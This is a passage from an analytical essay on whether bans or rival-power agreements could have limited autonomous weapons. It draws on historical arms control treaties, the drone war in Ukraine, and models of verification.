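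The submarine rules failed for a different reason. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, since even a merchant ship can ram it, and submarines have no room for another ship's crew. The naval powers still applied the old rules to submarines in the London treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, which Germany joined.

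Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rules on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. But Britain armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could radio a submarine's position to the nearest warship. Within weeks Germany was allowing some attacks without warning. The United States, which had also agreed to the rules, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after Pearl Harbor. So the rules restrained neither an aggressor nor a country that had just been attacked.

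Scharre and Lamberth think that a complete ban on submarines, which Britain proposed in 1921, might have worked better than rules about their use. A ban would have been clearer, but submarines were Germany's best means of cutting off a stronger naval power's supplies, and Hitler probably would not have done without them for long.

A rule that a person must approve each attack could run into the same difficulty as the submarine rules. Following it puts an army at little disadvantage while the radio link to a drone works. If the enemy jams the link, the rule forbids the drone to attack just when autonomy would be most useful.

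### Mines and cluster munitions

States that joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines destroyed more than 53 million mines or removed them from their arsenals, and by 2016, according to Scharre and Lamberth, 158 states had no stockpile left. Because the treaty bans production and possession as well as use, an army that changes its mind in a crisis has no mines ready. The drafters kept the ban itself absolute and put the exceptions in the definitions, so anti-vehicle mines remained legal.

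The treaty's effect on non-parties was uneven. Russia never joined and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The United States also stayed out, but it had largely stopped laying anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War and had suspended exports in 1992. Those decisions came before the treaty, so it can't have caused them, though the public anger that led to it probably influenced them. But in November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

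The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar pattern. In 2008, 94 states signed it, and 123 had joined by 2022. Russia, Ukraine and the United States were not among them. The United States began supplying cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted extensive use of cluster munitions in the war that year.

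Both treaties then began to lose members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025 and was, according to SIPRI, the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Five countries soon announced that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026.

All five states that withdrew border Russia. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so proximity did not make withdrawal inevitable. The five had complied for years, some of them destroying large stocks of mines, and they gave the required six months' notice before leaving. The treaty still has about 160 parties, but most of them do not expect a Russian army to cross their borders. Most of the members that did fear an invasion decided they wanted the option of using mines. The equivalent for a ban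 on autonomous weapons would be losing the states most likely to use them in war.

### Why the war in Ukraine rewarded autonomy

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter carrying an explosive. Its pilot wears video goggles and steers by radio from several kilometres away. The drone needs one signal to carry the pilot's commands and another to return the picture. An enemy jammer drowns them out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming is usually worst near the target, because vehicles and trenches have their own jammers. The link also tends to fail there without jamming, because a diving drone can drop behind a hill or a row of trees. The pilot therefore often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, when a small error is enough to miss.

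With final-approach guidance, the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot once the pilot has marked the target, so jamming the link can no longer stop the attack.

Pilots are also scarce. Each needs weeks of training and flies one drone at a time, and the enemy hunts drone crews. Guidance software makes the hardest part of the flight easier, so a less experienced pilot can hit a target. Blanchard likewise writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons can work without a constant link, help with shortages of front-line personnel and, if they are cheap, be treated as expendable.

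Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 15 per cent of the time and a guided one 75 per cent. A crew needs about seven piloted drones for each hit, but only one or two guided ones. In 20 flights, the same pilot scores 15 hits instead of three. An army short of drones and people would pay a good deal for that improvement, and the extra hardware is little more than a cheap processor.

Since 2024 both sides have also used an alternative to autonomy, flying large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them and cannot be jammed. This weakens the case that jamming made autonomy unavoidable. However, the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, and each drone still occupies a pilot for the whole flight, so it does not solve the shortage of pilots.

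A ban on autonomous weapons would still have let Ukraine and Russia use final-approach guidance, the kind of autonomy they found most useful, so it would have been easier to keep than it first appears. But guided drones sometimes lose their targets in smoke or behind trees, and engineers would have been constantly tempted to break the ban by letting the drones look for other targets.

### What the figures support

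The hit rates in the example are close to the best-known published ones. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar, the former Ukrainian adviser, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. She had good access to Ukrainian officials and developers, but the developers benefit from a high figure, and nobody has published a controlled trial.

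The improvement also depends on the starting hit rate. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported in February 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, which implies that up to 40 per cent did. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who had served in a Ukrainian drone team, wrote in June 2025 that 43 per cent of his team's flights hit the intended target, or between 20 and 30 per cent if he included missions the team had declined because of bad weather or faulty equipment. A guided drone that hits 75 per cent of the time would succeed less than twice as often as the team's flights did at 43 per cent. That would still be a large advantage, but much smaller than the fivefold one in the example.

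Drones with AI guidance were still rare when Bondar wrote. She counted about 10,000 among the nearly two million drones that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or half of one per cent. Helsing, a German firm, announced an order for 6,000 of its HX-2 attack drones in February 2025. Auterion, an American-German software firm, said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. These announcements do not show how many of the products reached the front or worked there. Ukrainian officials spoke of making more than four million drones in 2025, so even if all the Auterion kits arrived, they would have equipped fewer than one drone in a hundred.

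In most of the systems that companies describe publicly, a person still selects the target. Helsing, for example, says that a human operator makes the critical decisions. The clearest claim to the contrary came in June 2025, when Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. The Ukrainians had examined wreckage that contained an American-designed processor powerful enough for the task. The wreckage is good evidence that the drone could recognise images on board, but it cannot show how often, if ever, the drone chose a target without an operator.

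Specialists still disagreed about the state of the technology in 2026. Blanchard wrote that autonomous weapons were causing casualties in the war every day, while Bondar thought they still fell short of their promise. The two may be using the term differently. Blanchard is clearly right if guided drones count, but neither army has published the evidence needed to show that weapons that choose their own targets cause casualties every day.

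### A ban in 2018, with and without Russia

Suppose that in 2018 a conference had banned the use of weapons that select and attack people without further human input, but not of weapons that attack vehicles, ships or missiles. This ban would have been narrower than what most campaigners wanted at the time. It would have been close to one part of the treaty outlined in Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), which would prohibit weapons that pick human targets from data such as weight, heat or sound.

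Russia would almost certainly have refused to join a strong ban. It stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and in 2017 and 2018 it was resisting any new rule on autonomous weapons. The realistic counterfactual is therefore a strong ban without Russia.

It is less clear whether Ukraine would have signed. It joined the mine treaty in 2005, when it was at peace, but never joined the one on cluster munitions. By 2018 it had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas for four years, and would probably have been reluctant to renounce a new weapon that its enemy was keeping. But it also wanted closer ties with Europe, and many European governments would have been parties to the ban.

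If Ukraine had joined the ban, it would have given up nothing at first, because the relevant software was not ready in 2018 and was still unreliable in 2022. Its commitment to the ban would have been tested around 2024, when guidance computers became cheap and pilots became scarce.

Ukraine's conduct under the mine treaty is the best available guide to what it would have done under a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian forces had apparently fired rockets that scattered banned mines around the occupied city of Izium in 2022. Ukraine later accepted American mines. In July 2025, more than three years into the full-scale war, it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends. Ukraine went ahead despite objections from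 several other parties to the treaty.

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably have fared no better. Drones matter far more to Ukraine's defence than anti-personnel mines do, so Ukraine would have been more tempted to abandon the ban. It would have had a reason to comply, since it depends on governments that would have been parties to the ban. But those governments kept supplying arms after Ukraine suspended the mine treaty, and it could have expected the same tolerance again.

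Ukraine might also have stayed in the treaty and interpreted it loosely. Under a rule that distinguished people from objects, an army could have programmed drones to recognise trucks and bunkers and treated the soldiers inside as incidental. Germany evaded the Hague declaration of 1899, which banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, in a similar way. At Ypres in April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas, and their government pointed out that a canister is not a projectile.

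Reciprocity would also have been a weak restraint. Fear of retaliation discouraged armies from using gas partly because everyone could recognise a gas attack. If a drone kills a soldier after its link has failed, the survivors cannot tell whether a pilot chose him as the target. Ukrainian and Russian commanders would each have suspected the other side of using autonomous weapons, whether or not it was doing so.

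### Reported chemical attacks

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention meets far more of the conditions than a ban on autonomous weapons would have met. It has nearly universal membership, an organisation with its own inspectors, and the support of an old and powerful stigma against chemical weapons. Trabucco, a specialist in military law at the University of Copenhagen, uses it as an example of how institutions and taboos can strengthen a rule. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, yet there are serious reports of breaches in the war.

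Russian drones have reportedly dropped grenades of CS, a tear gas, into Ukrainian trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, reported in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025 that samples from the front contained CS. It did not say who had used it. The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence said in July 2025 that Russia's use of such chemicals had become widespread, and the Dutch linked it to at least three deaths. Ukraine had counted about 9,000 incidents by then. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against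 Ukraine.

The presence of CS is well established. The claims about who used it, and that chloropicrin was also used, come from governments that support Ukraine, though several have reached the same conclusion. Nobody has credibly reported nerve agents or mass gas attacks on the battlefield. The ban appears to have held for the worst chemicals but not for CS, a milder one that police forces use at home.

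Tear gas is one marginal case in a treaty with a mostly clear line, but a ban on autonomous weapons that choose human targets would have made nearly every guided drone a marginal case, because the prohibited and permitted versions can share all their parts.

### What a ban can still change

Defenders of humanitarian treaties can accept much of this and still argue that a ban would have been worthwhile. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions create a stigma that influences even armed groups and states that have not joined a treaty. There is some evidence for this among manufacturers. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. The company cited weak orders and the difficulty of getting export approval in the political climate of the time. The effect was limited, since the United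 States still had old cluster shells to send to Ukraine seven years later. Without new production, however, a government cannot replace the shells it uses or gives away.

A ban on autonomous weapons in 2018 would have faced no old stockpiles, and might have affected suppliers more than armies. If Germany had been a party and the treaty had banned transfers, German companies could not legally have sold Ukraine a drone that chose people as targets. They would have had a legal reason to require an operator to mark each target, and to design drones to crash or turn away if they lost their target. Customers could have changed the software, but most armies prefer to buy weapons that work as delivered.

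Treaties also influence weapon design in less predictable ways. The cluster munitions ban exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each one weighs more than four kilograms, can "detect and engage a single target object" and disables itself if it fails to explode. Australia insisted on an exemption that covered its SMArt artillery shells. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for an armoured vehicle and fire at it without a person choosing which one. Germany, a party to the ban, has supplied Ukraine with such shells. A treaty against indiscriminate weapons thus gave armies a reason to prefer weapons that select their own targets. An autonomous weapons ban that covered only attacks on people could similarly have encouraged engineers to perfect vehicle recognition.

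A rule that fails can still be useful later. The early limits on bombing did not protect cities in either world war, but lawyers and diplomats kept returning to them. In 1977, 78 years after the balloon declaration, states agreed on detailed rules to protect civilians from attack, including from the air. This is a reasonable argument for attempting a ban, but rules that took that long would have come too late to prevent a build-up in the 2020s.

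Commentators also disagree about whether states should have attempted a ban at all. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, argued that the United States, China and Russia were more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban, citing the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which all three joined. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the CCW's rules on the use of mines failed badly, as did the rules on submarines and bombing, while complete bans on particular weapons mostly succeeded. The two sides differ partly over what counts as success. Powerful states are more likely to join a treaty that regulates a weapon than one that bans it, but they then have to make difficult judgements in the middle of a battle, and they tend to decide in their own favour.

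A very narrow ban might have avoided both problems. Scharre and Lamberth think that rules for new weapons last longer if they concern a weapon's purpose rather than technical details, which go out of date. In 1868 European states banned explosive bullets under 400 grams. Armies have long ignored the weight limit and routinely fire lighter explosive projectiles at equipment. But they have generally not used bullets designed to explode inside a person, which the ban was meant to prevent.

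The equivalent for autonomous weapons could be a ban on machines that target people by face, sex, age or ethnicity. An army would give up little by accepting it, because none of these traits distinguishes enemy soldiers. The ban's purpose is easy to state, and violating it would carry a strong stigma. It might well have survived the war in Ukraine, and could have protected civilians from some of the worst uses of the technology, particularly by governments against their own populations.

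A ban would have done almost nothing to limit the build-up. The United States is buying autonomous weapons mainly for a possible war with China in the Pacific, where the targets would be ships, aircraft and missile launchers. Even the broader ban on weapons that target people would have left those programmes legal. It also would not have covered encounters between unmanned boats and aircraft that could start a crisis between the two countries.

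## Limits agreed between rival powers

To slow their competition, the United States, China and Russia would each have had to give up some weapons in return for the others doing the same. Rivals made such bargains over battleships in 1922, missile defences in 1972 and intermediate-range missiles in 1987. But for most of history, states have armed without any agreed limit.

### Why rivals seldom agree

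The usual explanation for why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons is that each side fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival's inspectors in, and both would then save the cost of the weapons. But inspectors who visit an air base to count missiles also see the shelters and guard posts, and that knowledge would be useful in an attack. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat.

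In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- **λ** is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period.
- **τ** is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is what the two sides save by avoiding a race or a war, and so the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance.
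- **G** is the gain from having the new weapon, compared with being caught and punished.
- **k** is the cost of the effort.

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. With the invented values S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, if λ is 0.1, the temptation is 3 and the rival needs to detect about 22 per cent of secret efforts. If λ is 0.2, the temptation is 7 and the rival needs to detect about 63 per cent. Doubling the speed of cheating almost triples the detection required here. This makes limits on autonomous weapons harder to sustain, because a state with 100,000 piloted drones might quickly convert many of them with new software.

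If spies and satellites can reach the required level of detection, the rivals can do without inspections. If not, they need inspections that are safe for the inspected state. Suppose the rival needs 63 per cent detection but inspections become dangerous above 50 per cent. No agreement is then possible, even though both sides would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

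Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because ministers feared that France would see how low British stocks were and stop believing Britain's promise of help against Germany.

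The theory explains which agreements rivals reach better than it explains whether they want one. In the model, a race is an expensive way to reach a settlement that the two sides could have negotiated, so a state that expects to win should accept the same advantage in a treaty. In practice, few governments will sign a treaty that concedes a superiority their rival has not yet built. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, therefore treats willingness to negotiate as a question that comes before enforcement.

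### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, later studied how technology affects this problem. They rated 24 military technologies on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much checking an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

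| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits agreed | Warships and aircraft: limits agreed, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which has no verification system. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Americans refused, but they could not devise a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless and were unwilling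 to let Soviet inspectors examine their satellites.

Like the lists of conditions for a lasting ban, these ratings came from researchers who already knew the outcomes. Political hostility also contributed substantially to the failure of the anti-satellite talks. But the pattern covers very different weapons and fits the trade-off well.

Small drones would have been hard to limit by treaty, because farmers, film crews and infantry fly nearly identical machines, and because inspectors in a drone factory would see technology that the owner uses in many other products. Autonomy adds to the difficulty because it is invisible from outside. Large uncrewed aircraft and ships would have been easier to limit, since a 20-tonne stealth aircraft has no civilian counterpart and a shipyard cannot easily hide a warship. A limit defined by size would not have required inspectors to examine software, and the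 naval powers limited battleships in roughly this way.

### Battleships, cruisers and Japan's exit

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. In Washington on 6 February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped their fleets. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the limits in tons:

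| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The powers abandoned their building programmes, named the battleships each could keep, and agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start new ones for ten years. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

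Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also limit the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States had a much larger economy, so the ratio would probably have been worse for Japan without a treaty.

The treaty provided for no inspections, but its signatories had to report the dimensions of each replacement ship and the date its keel was laid. Coe and Vaynman therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that it contained no cooperative monitoring at all. The main safeguard was that a battleship takes years to build in a place where spies can see it. The British Admiralty thought inspections of ship numbers and gun sizes unnecessary.

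The Washington treaty did not limit the number of warships below 10,000 tons with guns of eight inches or less, and navies soon competed to build cruisers right up to those limits. A conference in 1927 failed to stop them, and the London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers too, allowing Japan 108,400 tons of heavy ones, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. The Washington treaty also let the powers convert some unfinished battlecruisers and battleships into aircraft carriers. Its limit on battleships, the most prestigious ships of the day, thus helped to produce the carriers that replaced them. Two Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

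Nationalists in Japan protested against the London treaty, as the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records, and one of them shot the prime minister who had concluded it. In November 1934 Japan's ambassador in Washington said his country rejected ratios and wanted a common upper limit for all navies, according to the newspaper report *No Ratios*. Japan gave notice the next month, which the treaty allowed, as US Secretary of State Cordell Hull acknowledged in *Statement of the Secretary of State* (1934). But Japan had acted illegally by violating a separate treaty on China, according to an American telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

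EBSCO says that the naval race that followed helped to trigger the Second World War. This gives the treaties too much importance, since Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, while the limits were still in force. Coe and Vaynman conclude, more convincingly, that the limits reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade while other kinds of arming continued. Japan could verify compliance with the main limits, but it left the treaty because it no longer accepted an inferior position.

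### Missile defences and intermediate-range missiles

The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces serious nuclear arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which badly frightened leaders on both sides. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Americans wanted inspections and the Soviets refused. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits without inspections.

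Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe put more emphasis on how the missiles were deployed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested weapons with the same rockets from the same pads, but by the end of the decade it was putting the weapons in underground silos, which looked quite different from a space centre. The explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for autonomous weapons, because better sensors would help only if there were something visible to detect.

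The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The case for limiting defences was that a side able to stop most of a weakened retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and the other would build more missiles to get through. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) found that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and its own advantage together. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance. China was one of the challengers then, so the precedent is not encouraging for a later deal that needed its signature.

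The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted for 30 years. American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. The United States withdrew legally in 2002 because it wanted wider defences. The treaty prevented a costly race in interceptors, but the number of nuclear warheads rose steeply while it was in force.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required inspections because the missiles it covered travelled on trucks, and satellites could easily lose track of them. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded access to any missile site at any time. American officials later realised that they could not grant the same access, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. The second round produced narrower inspections. Soviet leaders had meanwhile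 decided that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military power.

Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that a less dangerous form of inspection can make an agreement possible. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending, had also come to power between the two rounds, and his leadership may have contributed as much to the agreement as the new inspection procedure did. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, including all the missiles of the banned types that they had declared.

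In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty. China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned ranges, and some American officials were glad to be free to match them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, argued more broadly that Washington overlooks violations to protect the negotiating process and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since American officials dated the first suspicious tests to as early as 2008, six years before the accusation. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a counterexample, because the United States complained about it for years and eventually got its way.

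Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, counted 128 arms control agreements since 1817 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no provision for oversight. They read this as weakness, which may be partly right, but the figure does not show how many of those agreements outsiders could check without the help of the state being checked. Their count of new agreements with independent verification is more telling, as it fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the following decade.

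### Three disputed missed chances

Historians have long argued about whether the nuclear powers could have stopped their arms race earlier. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and arranging controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

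People who think there was a real chance point out that the arsenal was tiny and that the scientists behind the plan had found a clever answer to the dual-use problem. If no country were allowed to run its own plutonium plant, any such plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. A less rigid offer, without Baruch's insistence on removing the veto over penalties, might have kept the talks going.

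Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and was unlikely to leave the Americans with the only arsenal while foreign inspectors toured his country. Truman was equally unwilling to disarm first. Changing the veto clause would not have affected either man's reasoning, so the sceptics have a much stronger case.

A much more modest proposal came in 1952, when a State Department panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, due on 1 November, and seeking an agreement with Moscow that neither country would test one. The agreement would not have needed inspectors, because debris from such a large explosion drifts across borders, where other countries can detect it. Neither side could have relied on an untested design, and if the Soviet Union had broken the agreement, the United States could have tested its own bomb soon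 afterwards. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, regarded the proposal's rejection as a lost opportunity.

Truman's senior advisers dismissed the idea in October, and the bomb exploded on schedule with a force of about ten megatons. Soviet scientists were already working on their own, and tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin and his circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. A six-month postponement might have found a more receptive Soviet government, because Stalin died in March 1953, though nobody in Washington could have foreseen that. The offer would probably have failed, but it would still have been sensible to make because the United States had little to lose by it.

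Autonomous weapons have no equivalent of that explosion. An engineer can test target-selection software in a simulator, and no instrument outside the building would record the test.

The dispute over multiple-warhead missiles is the closest parallel of the three. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. An attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 of the other's and has none left. If each of its missiles carries three warheads, it can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Both countries then have more reason to fire first in a crisis.

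The United States began flight tests of missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads in August 1968 and put the first into service in June 1970. For nearly two years, a ban on testing could have stopped them, and each side could have monitored the other's flights from outside its territory. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to six for a proposal that both countries suspend the deployment of strategic weapons. Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about the consequences of these missiles.

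The two governments' proposals that April suggest they were not close to an agreement. The United States proposed banning testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing, without inspections. The American plan would have left the United States with tested multiple-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviet plan would have let the Soviet Union catch up, with no way to check what its factories were making. The 1972 SALT agreements did not restrict multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union tested them in 1973.

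The best moment for a ban was probably before the American tests, when neither side had a lead to protect. The United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce talks in August 1968, but Lyndon Johnson called them off after Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia. A ban would still have required the Pentagon to give up a weapon it wanted, so it was possible but not close. The episode shows how quickly a lead can end the chance of a ban, because the country ahead wants to use its advantage and its rival won't accept terms that make that advantage permanent.

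### A three-power limit on large uncrewed weapons

Suppose that between 2014 and 2018 the United States, China and Russia had agreed not to deploy armed uncrewed aircraft heavier than five tonnes or armed uncrewed ships above 100 tons. The limit would have covered remotely piloted craft too, because satellite images cannot show whether a person or software is controlling a craft. Like the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the agreement would have run for a fixed period and allowed withdrawal with notice.

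A five-tonne limit would have exempted the American Reaper and the armed drones China was exporting. It would have covered craft like the X-47B, a 20-tonne American experimental aircraft that landed on a carrier in 2013, and China's Sharp Sword, a stealth drone that first flew that year. The American Sea Hunter, an unarmed trial vessel of about 140 tons, was launched in 2016. The powers had hardly any armed uncrewed craft of this size in service, so they would have had little to scrap.

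The idea was available, since Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, had been arguing for limits on armed uncrewed vehicles since before the Geneva talks began. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate, but a limit on hulls and airframes would not have depended on the state of the software. Telling an armed aircraft from a large surveillance drone would have been harder, because bombs can be carried inside the fuselage. No government is known to have proposed such a limit, so by the strictest standard for counterfactuals it was never a real option.

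Washington would have been reluctant to accept limits. In November 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy that relied partly on autonomy to preserve its lead over China and Russia. But in 2016 the Navy, for its own reasons, changed its planned carrier-based combat drone into a tanker, so accepting limits might not have required an enormous sacrifice.

China's position resembled Japan's. It would have refused a ratio that made American superiority permanent. An equal limit would have been easier to accept, but a country that expects to catch up has less reason to stop than Japan had in 1922. China had accepted limits elsewhere, notably in a 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states that capped troops near their borders and allowed inspections. But it had never accepted a numerical limit on its forces in a treaty with the United States.

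Russia's conduct makes acceptance look least likely. It annexed Crimea in March 2014, despite promising in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and Washington then cut off most military contacts. In November 2015 Russian television showed plans for a huge, uncrewed nuclear torpedo, which Vladimir Putin formally announced in 2018. He presented it and other new weapons as an answer to the missile defences the United States had pursued since leaving the 1972 treaty. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some of these "exotic" weapons fell outside New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces. Russia would have had to cancel the torpedo or insist on an exception for it.

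If Russia had signed a limit on uncrewed weapons, it might have complied for some years. It broke the INF Treaty, according to the United States, but it met New START's limits on time in February 2018. New START covered large, countable weapons and restrained American forces that worried Moscow. The INF Treaty banned missiles that Russia wanted against its neighbours and could hide on trucks. Large uncrewed ships and aircraft are more like the weapons under New START. But Russia suspended that treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and would probably have suspended a limit on uncrewed weapons too.

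Even perfect compliance would have done little to slow the build-up, which consists overwhelmingly of small machines. The limit would have allowed all the millions of American drones that Pete Hegseth wants, as well as the uncrewed boats, weighing about a tonne, that Ukraine has used to sink Russian warships. It might even have hastened the shift towards small weapons, as the Washington treaty encouraged navies to build cruisers. But it could have reduced one source of escalation in a crisis by keeping large uncrewed armed craft out of places such as the Taiwan Strait. That benefit would have been modest so far, because few such craft are in service, but it would grow as navies buy more of them.

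A rule on nuclear launch would have had a better chance. The three powers could have promised that only a person would decide to launch. They could not have excluded machines altogether, because computers already processed the warnings of an attack. Checking the promise would have been nearly impossible, since no state will show a rival its nuclear command system. But the temptation to cheat would have been fairly low, because a leader gains little from letting software start a nuclear war.

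The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case. According to former officials, it could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. A rule requiring a human decision could have allowed even this system.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join them. A similar statement was probably possible some years earlier, at least between Washington and Beijing, and would have required both to give up very little. It might have removed a small chance of an enormous disaster, but it would not have reduced the number of drones either country bought.

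## Verification: what could have been checked, and how

A government gains little by secretly letting software decide on a nuclear launch, so a promise not to do so might hold without inspectors. But an army that secretly lets its drones choose their own targets may win battles with them, so a rival that keeps its promise has good reason to want proof that others are keeping theirs. That proof is hard to get, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that for some weapons the conversion could be as simple as throwing a switch in the software.

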